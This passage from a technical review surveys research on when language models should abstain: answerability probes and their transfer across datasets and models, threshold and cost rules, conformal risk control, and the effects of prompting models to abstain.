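Training reduces errors on the training questions by using any cue that helps, including ones that exist only in that dataset. If the unanswerable questions in one dataset happen to have shorter passages, training will teach the model to treat a short passage as a sign that the answer is missing. A difference of averages also picks up passage length, but it isn't optimized to use whichever cue best predicts the labels.

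Thresholds also explain part of the gap. The trained methods kept the threshold they had learned, while the direction's threshold for each dataset was the median of its scores on 800 questions from that dataset. Finding the median requires no labels but does require a sample of the new questions.

In a related experiment, Luo and colleagues trained the edit on MuSiQue, with the model choosing among two answers and "cannot answer". They then tested it on two other datasets. In αNLI, the model picks which of two explanations better fits a pair of observations, and in HellaSwag, it picks which of two endings better continues a text. Resetting the threshold without labels raised accuracy from 73.3% to 81.0% on αNLI and from 68.2% to 74.4% on HellaSwag, so a misplaced threshold explained much of the apparent failure to transfer. But the unmodified model still scored higher when its own threshold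 was reset in the same way, reaching 81.5% on αNLI and 78.4% on HellaSwag.

Luo and colleagues ran a fairer test of training by giving a small classifier and a direction the same data and the same kind of threshold. They fitted each to activations from three of their passage datasets and tested it as a gate on the fourth. The direction led by 3.0 points on SQuAD and 3.4 on RepLiQA, and the two tied on curated MuSiQue. Directions seem to transfer better than classifiers that use the same activations, but by much less than in the headline comparison.

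Training on more varied data also helps. Training the edit on a mixture of αNLI and MuSiQue, without increasing the number of examples, reduced its false-abstention rate on HellaSwag from 26.9% to 9.9%. Resetting the threshold then brought no further improvement.

The median threshold has its own serious limitation, because it always flags half of the questions. That is ideal for these test sets, which are half unanswerable. But if only 10 of 100 questions were unanswerable, the median would still flag 50, even if the scores ranked all 100 correctly. Those 50 would include 40 of the 90 answerable questions, a false-abstention rate of 44%. A different percentile would avoid this, but choosing one requires estimating what share of users' questions will be unanswerable.

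### The layer and the model also matter

Luo and colleagues also compared directions from five datasets by AUROC. This time they chose each direction's layer by how well it separated the questions in that direction's own dataset. In Qwen2.5-7B, the average AUROC on the other datasets was 0.88 and the lowest was 0.77. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the average was 0.74 and the lowest was 0.47.

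The smaller model's direction from RepLiQA had an AUROC of 0.999 on RepLiQA but 0.55 on SQuAD, which shows how misleading a test on familiar questions can be. Directions in the same model had transferred well in the main comparison, where the researchers chose the layer by its effect on the model's replies. This supports Lavi and colleagues' case for choosing directions by their effect on replies, although the two experiments also used different datasets.

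Luo and colleagues tested whether a transferred direction improves the final responses by using one from full MuSiQue as a gate on the other datasets. The score counts correct answers to answerable questions and abstentions on unanswerable ones. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if necessary, so the model could abstain even without a gate. Each cell gives the score without the gate, with it, and with a perfect gate.

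| | SQuAD 2.0 | RepLiQA | MuSiQue, curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.1 → 72.6 (93.0) | 43.9 → 71.1 (78.6) | 56.0 → 60.9 (72.6) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.2 → 64.6 (91.8) | 60.2 → 56.7 (81.5) | 58.5 → 58.8 (63.7) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.6 → 82.7 (94.5) | 62.2 → 74.6 (81.6) | 62.5 → 62.4 (66.0) |

The gate helped the smallest model on every dataset, but it helped the largest only on RepLiQA. On MuSiQue, the largest model could answer only 32% of the answerable questions, so even a perfect gate would have raised its score by just 3.5 points. The gate made the 3-billion-parameter model's responses worse on two of the three datasets. For that model, the selection procedure picked the second-to-last layer, which separated MuSiQue's questions best but was a poor choice for the other datasets.

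### When the model changes instead of the questions

A direction may also stop working when further training changes the model. Luo and colleagues measured this problem because they also wanted to use the trained edit to improve the answers themselves. Training the edit on αNLI answers raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on that task from 50.8% to 72.5%, but it also changed the activations that the direction is used to score.

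In this experiment, each αNLI question had four versions. One was complete, two each lacked one of the two observations, and one had unrelated text in place of both. Only the version with unrelated text counted as unanswerable. The direction separated the complete versions from the unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.962 in the unmodified model, 0.913 with the edit and 0.811 with a LoRA adapter.

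Their remedy was to estimate what the activations would have been without the change. If $\mathbf{h}_{\text{on}}$ is the activation vector with the edit switched on and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{off}}$ the vector for the same input with it off, they trained a small network $M$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert M(\mathbf{h}_{\text{on}})-\mathbf{h}_{\text{off}}\rVert^2 ,$$

and then applied the old direction to $M(\mathbf{h}_{\text{on}})$. Training $M$ requires running both versions of the model on the same inputs, but no labels. It raised the AUROC to 0.944 with the edit and fully restored it with LoRA. On HellaSwag, which had played no part in the fitting, $M$ recovered 63% of the loss from the edit and 77% of the loss from LoRA.

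The complete system answers and scores the question in one pass through the model. It gave the correct response to 75.3% of the αNLI questions, compared with 37.5% for the unmodified model, which never abstained. Running the model twice, once with the edit to get the answer and once without it to get the score, also gave 75.3%. On HellaSwag, however, adding the edit to the direction raised the result only from 60.2% to 60.6%.

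Replacing text may also have made the unanswerable versions artificially easy to spot. A direction could separate them from the answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.905 as early as layer 11 of 28, before Luo and colleagues think the model could judge sufficiency. The repair was less complete on SQuAD, where people had written the unanswerable questions. The edit lowered the AUROC there from 0.836 to 0.782, and $M$ raised it to 0.811. In larger models the edit did less damage, so there was less to repair.

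### Different reasons for unanswerability

Passages without the answer are only one kind of unanswerable question. *Knowing When Not to Answer* tests whether a probe trained on one reason for unanswerability works on another. The researchers used six models with 8 to 31 billion parameters and two datasets for each of three reasons:

- The question omits something: the maths sets SUM and UMWP.
- The passage omits the answer: SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue.
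- Nobody knows: SelfAware and KUQ.

For each model, they trained a logistic-regression probe on each dataset and tested it on the others without adjustment. The table gives the AUROC range across the six models.

| Training and test questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SUM and UMWP, in either direction | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD and MuSiQue, in either direction | 0.77–0.90 |
| Maths and SQuAD, in either direction | 0.38–0.94 |
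| Maths and MuSiQue, in either direction | 0.17–0.90 |
| Trained on SelfAware, tested on SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

Probes worked fairly well on a new dataset if its questions were unanswerable for the same reason as the training questions. When the reason differed, the results ranged from excellent to far below chance. One probe had an AUROC of 0.17, so a gate relying on it would mostly withhold answers to questions that can be answered.

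Much of this instability comes from the choice of layer. For each model, the researchers first chose the layer where probes did best on average within four of the datasets. At that layer, transfer between maths and passages ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. Adding MuSiQue and KUQ to the average changed the best layer in three of the six models, and the lowest transfer score between maths and SQuAD fell to 0.38. A developer with no examples of the new questions could not tell which layer to use.

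The researchers also trained one probe on several reasons for not knowing at once, leaving out one reason at a time and testing on it. In Gemma 4 12B, the probe's AUROC on the left-out reason was 0.92 for passages, 0.86 for questions that nobody can answer and 0.73 for maths. These figures are optimistic, because they come from the layer that did best on the left-out questions.

### How much of the signal is wording

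A probe can also succeed by detecting how people phrase unanswerable questions. To measure this, the researchers trained a classifier on word frequencies alone. It uses TF-IDF, a standard score that gives more weight to a word the more often it appears in a text and the fewer texts contain it. In its simplest form, the score of word $w$ in text $d$ is

$$\text{tf-idf}(w,d)=\text{count}(w,d)\times\log\frac{N}{n_w},$$

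where $N$ is the number of texts and $n_w$ the number that contain $w$. A word that appears in all 1,000 texts scores 0, because $\log 1=0$. If a word appears in only 50 of them, each use adds $\log 20$, or about 3.0. The classifier ignores word order and has no access to the language model.

On both SelfAware and KUQ, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.94. Both datasets take their answerable questions from collections of factual questions, but their unanswerable questions were written or gathered separately, so the two groups differ in style. A word-frequency classifier trained on either dataset reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91 on the other. A probe that transfers between SelfAware and KUQ may therefore only be detecting a style the datasets share.

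The probes must use something beyond word frequencies, because they did far better than the word-frequency classifier on SUM and MuSiQue, whose questions come in nearly identical answerable and unanswerable versions. The classifier scored 0.24 on SUM and 0.48 on MuSiQue. Its SUM score is probably so low because each test question closely resembled a training question with the opposite label.

That leaves two explanations for why SelfAware probes fail on maths. The model may have a separate representation for questions that nobody can answer, in which case a gate needs a separate probe for them. Or the probes may have learned the style of SelfAware's questions, and better training data might be enough to fix that.

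To tell these apart, the researchers removed the wording cues from the activations. They fitted a model that predicts the activation vector $\mathbf{x}(q)$ from the question's TF-IDF scores $\mathbf{t}(q)$, and kept only what it could not predict:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{x}}(q)=\mathbf{x}(q)-f(\mathbf{t}(q)).$$

They then trained new probes on $\tilde{\mathbf{x}}$. Within SelfAware, these still had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92, so the activations contain information about those questions that word frequencies do not. The table shows how well SelfAware probes transferred.

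| | To SUM, original activations | To SUM, wording removed | To and from KUQ, wording removed | To both maths sets, wording removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

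Removing wording cues improved transfer to SUM in every model, and by more than 0.2 in three of them, so some of the original failure was due to style. If the models also had a separate representation for questions nobody can answer, a SelfAware probe should transfer much better to KUQ than to maths. That was clearly true only in Granite. In three models the difference was just 0.02, and in both Gemma models the probes transferred better to maths.

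Comparing the angles between directions was also inconclusive. In the original activations of all six models, the SelfAware direction was 5 to 16 degrees farther from the maths and passage directions than those two were from each other. But angles depend on how the activations are scaled, and a few entries with unusually large variation can dominate them. After the researchers rescaled the activations to even out the variation, the gap was no longer reliably positive in any model, and it was significantly negative in three.

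The researchers conclude that the question remains open and that answering it requires a dataset that pairs answerable and unanswerable questions with similar wording. For example, mathematicians know that every even number from 4 to 1,000 is the sum of two primes, but nobody knows whether this holds for all even numbers above 2. A word-frequency classifier would find few differences between the questions in such pairs.

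### From single questions to conversations

In a conversation, a question may be unanswerable at first and become answerable later. *Knowing When Not to Answer* includes 423 generated conversations in which a user reveals a task one piece at a time. In one, the user asks how much money Maria will raise by selling muffins, and gives the number of trays, the muffins per tray, the share she gives away and the price in separate messages. The model can work out the answer, \$108, only once it has all four. The other tasks involve writing short Python functions and turning data into sentences.

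Four models replied to every message, and the researchers collected the models' activations just before each reply. This gave 1,661 points at which a probe could predict whether the user had given enough information.

Probes trained on single questions did badly when applied to conversations. In the middle and late layers, where they work best on single questions, their AUROC was only 0.20 to 0.55 in three of the four models. They did better in the first one or two layers (0.77 to 0.85), but activations there still largely reflect the words themselves. In 74% to 98% of conversations, the probes classified the information as sufficient too early, typically by one or two turns. A system that relied on them would stop asking for missing details too soon.

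The direction that separates incomplete from complete conversations differs greatly from the directions for single questions. It was 57 to 81 degrees away from the closest combination of them, where 90 degrees would mean no overlap. The model's own earlier replies account for some of this difference. Removing them from Granite's conversations raised the best AUROC from 0.789 to 0.829 and reduced the angle from 81 to 79 degrees. The study does not fully explain the large difference that remained.

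Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached an AUROC of 0.925 to 0.935, but they may not have solved the problem. A score based only on how far through the conversation each message came did about as well, at 0.934, because the user is more likely to have said enough by the later messages.

To remove most of this advantage, the researchers compared only messages at the same position in their conversations, such as the third message of each. The probes then averaged 0.79 to 0.81, depending on the model. A word-frequency classifier that saw only the user's messages scored 0.79. The activations contain the information, but there is no evidence that they add anything to the user's words. For these conversations, a developer could get the same result from a simple text classifier. Real conversations are less regular than generated ones, so word frequencies might be less informative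 in them.

### Predicting correct answers on new subjects

A model can also be wrong about an answerable question, so it matters whether probes for correctness transfer too. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used the activations at the last token of each TriviaQA question to find the direction from questions a model answered wrongly to those it answered correctly. They then tested this direction on other subjects.

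The main comparison was a classifier that takes a numerical representation of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model, and predicts whether the model being tested will answer correctly. It serves a similar purpose to the word-frequency classifier but captures meaning as well as vocabulary. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

| Test questions | Direction from TriviaQA | Text classifier from TriviaQA |
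|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K maths problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the direction in five of the six models, but on the next four sets the direction did better in 23 of 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that the direction captures something about the model and not only the wording of trivia questions, since a method that relied on wording should have lost its advantage as the text classifier did.

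The signal may still capture familiarity more than accuracy. In Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring correct answers included the birth years of Albert Einstein and Charles Darwin, but the model's answer for A. A. Milne, which was ten years too late, also scored highly. A measure of familiarity would transfer across factual questions and still miss errors about famous people, as the sceptics predict.

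The direction did barely better than chance on GSM8K. A factual question mostly tests whether the model has stored the answer, and signs of this may appear as soon as the model has read the question. Success on a maths problem with several steps also depends on calculations that the model has not yet done at that point. This could explain why the direction worked on simple arithmetic but not on longer problems.

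The activations still contained some information about whether the models would answer GSM8K questions correctly. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues derived the direction from GSM8K questions instead of trivia, accuracy in predicting right and wrong answers rose from 50% to about 66%. (These figures appear to give right and wrong answers equal weight. The models got most GSM8K questions wrong, so always predicting an error would otherwise have scored well above 50%.) The trivia direction is therefore the wrong one for these problems, and more trivia does not help, since results on GSM8K stayed near chance as the researchers varied the number of trivia questions from 160 to more than 48,000.

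Directions from narrow sets of questions usually transferred less well than the one from TriviaQA. Those from questions about cities and birth years worked on some other sets but not all. Most of the narrow sets' directions were nearly perpendicular to each other. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that some of these directions capture cues specific to one dataset, and that such cues are less useful in TriviaQA because its questions are varied.

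A direction may rank new questions well even when its threshold is useless for them. On the city questions, the trivia direction had an AUROC of 0.84 in Ministral 8B, but the threshold from TriviaQA gave an accuracy of 50%. A direction and threshold derived from city questions reached 77%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the trivia direction had the same AUROC, and accuracy was 52% with the trivia threshold and 76% with the direction and threshold from city questions.

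## Where to set the threshold and how many answers it costs

Even a score that ranks questions perfectly doesn't determine how many of them the system should answer. Someone has to choose a threshold, and a strict one can withhold so many good answers that users would be better off if the system never abstained. The best threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does and how often users ask unanswerable questions, and the model's activations don't contain either piece of information.

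### The break-even point

The break-even point for training rewards also works as a threshold for a gate. If a right answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-c$, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p-c\,(1-p)$ on average. This is above zero when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times the reward for a right one, for example, the system should answer only when its answer is more than 90% likely to be right. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces this way of setting the threshold to work by Chow in 1970.

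Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in a test's instructions and setting the penalty for a wrong answer to $t/(1-t)$. Answering then raises the expected score only when the probability of being right exceeds $t$. They found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", which encourages guessing. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which evaluates commercial systems that search documents, uses a penalty of $c=4$, which gives a threshold of 80%.

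Models that decide for themselves whether to answer behave as if they had such a threshold. In the multiple-choice test by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, and Gemma 3 27B when its confidence was about 39%. By the rule above, GPT-4o acted as if one wrong answer cancelled out 3.3 right ones, and Gemma as if it cancelled out 0.6.

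The rule needs a probability, so a probe's raw score must first be converted into one. This is usually done with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from scores to outcomes on labelled questions. But a probe for answerability gives only the probability $a$ that the question has an answer. If the model gets a share $r$ of answerable questions right, and the probe's score doesn't predict which ones, the probability of a right answer is $a\times r$. With $r=0.6$ and $c=1$, the system should answer only when $a$ exceeds 0.83. With $c=3$ it should never answer, because even when a question certainly has an answer, the model has only a 60% chance of getting it right.

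The number of right answers lost per error avoided also shows whether a whole gate is worthwhile. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error $-c$. A gate that withholds $L$ right answers and prevents $E$ errors changes the total score by $cE-L$, so it beats having no gate when $L/E<c$. The SimpleQA gate on Llama 3.3 70B lost 0.26 right answers per error avoided, so it raises the score when the penalty for an error is more than about a quarter of a point. If the penalty is above about 1 point, the answers the gate still lets through would lower the total score, and abstaining on everything would be better.

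### When few questions are unanswerable

In most of the tests described so far, about half of the questions are unanswerable. The share is probably much smaller among the questions users ask a real system. The system described at the start abstains on 75% of unanswerable questions and 20% of answerable ones. The table shows what it does with 2,000 questions.

| | 40% unanswerable | 5% unanswerable |
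|---|---|---|
| Warranted abstentions | 600 | 75 |
| False abstentions | 240 | 380 |
| Share of abstentions that are false | 29% | 84% |

With 5% unanswerable questions, about five abstentions in six are mistaken, although the system is exactly as good at telling the two kinds apart. If $\pi$ is the share of unanswerable questions, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-abstention rate, the share of mistaken abstentions is

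$$\frac{(1-\pi)f}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}.$$

For even half of its abstentions to be correct, this system would have to cut its false-abstention rate from 20% to below 4% while still detecting as many unanswerable questions.

Some false abstentions lose no right answers, because the model would have answered wrongly. Suppose the model would answer every question without the gate and get 60% of the answerable ones right, and the gate withholds right and wrong answers to answerable questions at the same rate. If 5% of questions are unanswerable, the gate withholds 228 right answers and prevents 227 errors, so it helps only if an error does more harm than a right answer does good. If 40% are unanswerable, it withholds 144 right answers and prevents 696 errors, which is worthwhile even if an error does much less harm than a right answer does good.

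### Setting a limit on errors

Developers who can't quantify the harm of an error can instead limit how often errors occur. Conformal risk control uses labelled calibration questions to set a threshold so that the limit holds on average. It works with any score, including a probe's, as long as neither the probe nor the model was trained on the calibration questions.

Suppose there are $n=499$ calibration questions and the developer wants the system to answer at most $\alpha=5\%$ of questions wrongly. Answering an unanswerable question counts as an error. The developer sorts the system's answers from most to least certain and goes down the list to wrong answer number

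$$j=\lfloor (n+1)\,\alpha\rfloor=\lfloor 500\times 0.05\rfloor=25 .$$

The threshold is the certainty of the 25th wrong answer to the calibration questions, counting down from the most certain. The system gives only answers that are more certain than this, so it gives at most 24 wrong answers to those questions. If there are fewer than 25 wrong answers in total, the system can give every answer.

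This works because a user's question, if it comes from the same source as the others, is equally likely to take any place among them. Adding it makes 500 questions, and the user receives a wrong answer only if that answer is one of the 25 most certain wrong answers in the 500. The chance of that is at most 25/500, or 5%.

The 5% limit applies to errors as a share of all questions, not of the answers users see. If the system answered only 100 of the 499 questions and got 24 wrong, it would meet the limit even though 24% of its answers were wrong.

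In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) applied the method to Qwen3-8B on two sets of competition maths problems. They first trained the model to finish within a fixed number of tokens. Their score was the average surprise of the least expected 10% of tokens in the text after the model's reasoning, based on the model's own token probabilities. They used a limit of 6.5% and calibrated separately on each problem set. The last column is calculated from the other two.

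| | Right, % of problems | Wrong, % of problems | Wrong, % of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 4,000 tokens | 41.4 → 33.9 | 18.9 → 7.1 | 31 → 17 |
| DAPO, 8,000 tokens | 57.5 → 39.1 | 26.4 → 5.9 | 31 → 13 |
| Omni-MATH, 4,000 tokens | 29.3 → 16.7 | 30.3 → 5.8 | 51 → 26 |
| Omni-MATH, 8,000 tokens | 38.8 → 18.0 | 41.8 → 6.5 | 52 → 27 |

On Omni-MATH, the errors stayed within the limit, but about a quarter of the remaining answers were wrong and the system had lost roughly half of its right answers. One result on DAPO, 7.1%, exceeded the limit, which can happen because the guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, not for every set. Chen and Li found that 28 of 36 calibrated settings met their limit on the test problems.

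The number of answers lost to the limit depends on the score. Replacing the surprise score with one based on the model's full next-token probabilities raised right answers on DAPO at 8,000 tokens from 39.1% to 43.7%, while errors rose only from 5.9% to 6.2%. *IntroConformal* (2026), which tests models that process images and text, likewise reports that different scores kept errors within the guaranteed level, but one required far more abstention than another. *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025) tries to recover some of the loss by letting the system give a single answer, return a set of plausible answers, or abstain.

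Limiting errors among the answers given is harder. Suppose a model gets a share $\mu$ of all questions wrong and the developer wants at most a share $\alpha$ of its answers to be wrong. Even a perfect score, which withheld only wrong answers, would have to withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

of them. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates this minimum for several open models with a 10% limit. On TriviaQA, where the models averaged 44% errors, they would have to abstain on at least 38% of questions. On an open version of Natural Questions, where they averaged 80% errors, the minimum is 78%.

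Showing that a threshold keeps the error rate below 10% takes many accepted answers. Chen and Li calculate that someone who tests ten thresholds, and allows a 10% risk of wrongly approving one, needs at least 44 accepted calibration answers, all correct, to approve a threshold. Splitting that risk evenly leaves 1% per threshold, and if the true error rate were 10%, 44 correct answers in a row would occur by chance just under 1% of the time.

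Both kinds of limit fail when users' questions differ from the calibration questions. Chen and Li's smaller model made so few errors on DAPO that the calibrated threshold let every answer through. With the same threshold on Omni-MATH, the system got 9.8% of problems wrong at 4,000 tokens and 12.8% at 8,000, against a limit of 6.5%. Kotte took thresholds set on one dataset and used them on another, with datasets on which the models' error rate was above the limit. The error rate among the answers given still exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold continually from feedback did not fix this. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also tunes its thresholds on separate questions but claims no formal guarantee, partly for this reason.

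A difference in the share of unanswerable questions between calibration and use is enough to void the guarantee. If half the questions in the calibration benchmark are unanswerable but only 5% of users' questions are, the limit isn't guaranteed to hold for those users, and the threshold may be far stricter than they need.

### A probe gate and a one-line instruction

*Knowing When Not to Answer* tests a gate on kinds of question that were not used to set its threshold. The 2,368 questions come from SUM, UMWP, SQuAD and SelfAware, and half are unanswerable. For each reason a question can be unanswerable, the researchers trained the probe only on questions with other reasons. They converted its score to a probability by Platt scaling, and the system abstained when the estimated probability that a question was unanswerable passed 0.5. The table gives the share of questions that got a right answer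 or a warranted abstention.

| | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.378 | 0.378 | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| Probe gate | 0.589 | 0.525 | 0.609 | 0.515 |
| One-line instruction to abstain | 0.636 | 0.611 | 0.663 | 0.582 |

The gate scored higher than the unmodified models but lower than the instruction. A system that abstained on every question would have scored 0.50, so the gate's lead over the unmodified models is weak evidence that it abstained on the right questions.

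The researchers traced the problem with Qwen and Granite to the threshold. The gate withheld 94% to 99% of the answers to maths questions and none of the answers on SQuAD, so it made nearly the same decision for every question in each group. Yet the scores ranked questions better than chance in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. With the same number of abstentions, a perfect detector would have beaten the instruction.

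Moving the threshold did not rescue the gate. A higher threshold means fewer abstentions.

| Threshold | Correct responses | Abstains on unanswerable | False abstentions | Answerable, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.1 | 57.5% | 88.8% | 72.6% | 26.2% |
| Qwen, 0.5 | 58.9% | 86.1% | 64.3% | 31.7% |
| Qwen, 0.9 | 60.3% | 78.1% | 47.5% | 42.4% |
| Granite, 0.1 | 54.8% | 84.1% | 73.0% | 25.4% |
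| Granite, 0.5 | 52.6% | 72.6% | 58.6% | 32.5% |
| Granite, 0.9 | 44.1% | 38.3% | 23.7% | 49.9% |

Qwen did best at the highest threshold, while Granite peaked at 54.9% between 0.2 and 0.3. The best threshold for one model was a poor choice for the other, and neither model reached the instruction's score at any threshold.

The balanced test also understates how much these false abstentions would matter in ordinary use. If only 5% of questions were unanswerable and Granite's rates stayed the same, it would respond correctly to about 35% of all questions with the gate at 0.5. Without a gate, it would respond correctly to at least 47%, because it still answered 49.9% of the answerable questions correctly at a threshold of 0.9, and removing the gate can't lower that figure. The gate could still be worthwhile if errors were harmful enough, but it would reduce the number of correct responses.

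### Deciding when to ask in a conversation

In a conversation, the model can ask for missing information instead of abstaining. The same researchers tested this on the generated conversations described earlier, with a simulated user who answers questions about details not yet revealed. When the gate fires, the model asks one clarifying question. The table shows the share of conversations that ended with a correct result.

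| | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.764 | 0.598 | 0.506 | 0.811 |
| Instruction to ask when unsure | 0.759 | 0.811 | 0.459 | 0.766 |
| Recap before the final answer | 0.837 | 0.825 | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Probe gate | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.584 | 0.853 |
| Gate with the true labels | 0.721 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.861 |

The researchers trained these probes on other conversations of the same kind, so the threshold was better suited to the task. When the gate triggered a question, information was missing 74% to 88% of the time, compared with 54% to 58% for questions asked at random moments. The gate came within 0.08 of one that used the true labels for whether the user had said enough.

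But even a perfect probe would not have helped much. The recap, which comes before the model's final answer and restates everything the user has said, beat the true-label gate by more than 0.11 in Qwen and Granite and was within 0.03 of it in the other two models. In Qwen, the true-label gate did worse than no gate. The main obstacle was therefore how the models used the answers to their questions.

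The researchers also tried a threshold derived from costs, as in the break-even rule. An extra exchange cost $\kappa=0.1$, and asking when the user had already said enough cost a further $\lambda=0.7$. If a premature answer costs 1 and the model gets a share $r$ of complete tasks right, asking is worthwhile when the probability that information is missing exceeds

$$\frac{\kappa+\lambda-1+r}{r+\lambda}.$$

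With $r=0.6$, the formula gives a threshold of 0.31. Using it changed success by less than 0.03 in three models and lowered Gemma's from 0.584 to 0.407. The threshold may be poor because the formula overstates the harm of a premature answer, which the models often corrected once the missing details arrived.

### What an instruction to abstain changes

A one-line instruction is easy to add and beat the gate on single questions, but a test in which half the questions are unanswerable favours anything that makes a model abstain more. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how such prompts affect models' responses to questions that have an answer. They had three commercial models, including GPT-5.4-nano, judge whether conclusions in logic problems were true or false, and then added "Unknown" as a third option.

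When "Unknown" was added as an option, the models chose it on 34.5% of the problems that had a definite answer, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding an irrelevant word instead, such as "Cerulean", had nearly the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. On ordinary questions with four options, adding "Unknown" lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

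When Ling and colleagues removed the option to abstain again, the models got about 66% of the problems they had abandoned right. Guessing would give 50%. If a model knew a share $k$ of the answers and guessed the rest, then $k+(1-k)/2=0.66$, so $k$ is about one third. The model would have been unsure about the other two thirds. By the break-even rule, abstaining on the whole group would be sensible if the penalty for an error were more than about twice the reward for a right answer. But nobody had told the models that errors carried a penalty, so the extra option alone changed how willing they were to answer.

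The models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of the problems that had no determinate answer, so they were not choosing it blindly. But if only 5% of problems were of that kind, nearly nine in ten of their abstentions would be mistaken. Mistaken abstention may be less common in larger models. In the Gemma 4 family, instruction tuning made the two smaller models choose "Unknown" much more often but had little effect on the two larger ones.

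An instruction could avoid this by stating the threshold, as Kalai and colleagues propose. Moon tested that on 12 versions of four small open models, using factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Explicitly offering the option to abstain had a large effect, but the stated threshold had almost none. At a threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 points.

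Larger models do somewhat better. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma 3 27B what threshold to use, its abstentions depended on both the threshold and its confidence, but they depended on its confidence only about two thirds as strongly as they should have. Moon also cites a test in which four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that always abstained.

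Training did not make the threshold reliable either. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. The model then answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at a threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but over 90% when asked to reply in a few words.

The alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used labelled questions to convert the probability of "yes" into an estimated probability that the answer was right, and gave the answer only if that estimate exceeded the threshold. The score below is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for an abstention, which leads to the same break-even rule. It is reported as the gain over always abstaining.

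| Threshold $t$ | Answered: "I abstain" line | Answered: outside threshold | Gain: "I abstain" line | Gain: outside threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 46% | 0.025 | 0.092 |
| 75% | 9% | 17% | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| 90% | 8% | 4% | −0.005 | 0.001 |

The outside threshold was clearly better at 50%, mainly because the models answered far more questions with it. At the stricter settings both methods gained almost nothing, and at 75% the difference between them could be due to chance. Perfect selection would have gained 0.119 at 75%, so most of the possible benefit would have required a better score.

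These results also depended on labels from the same questions. When Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, the system answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than it would have by always abstaining. Calibrating on PopQA and testing on TriviaQA made it too cautious instead, though it still beat the "I abstain" line at 50%.
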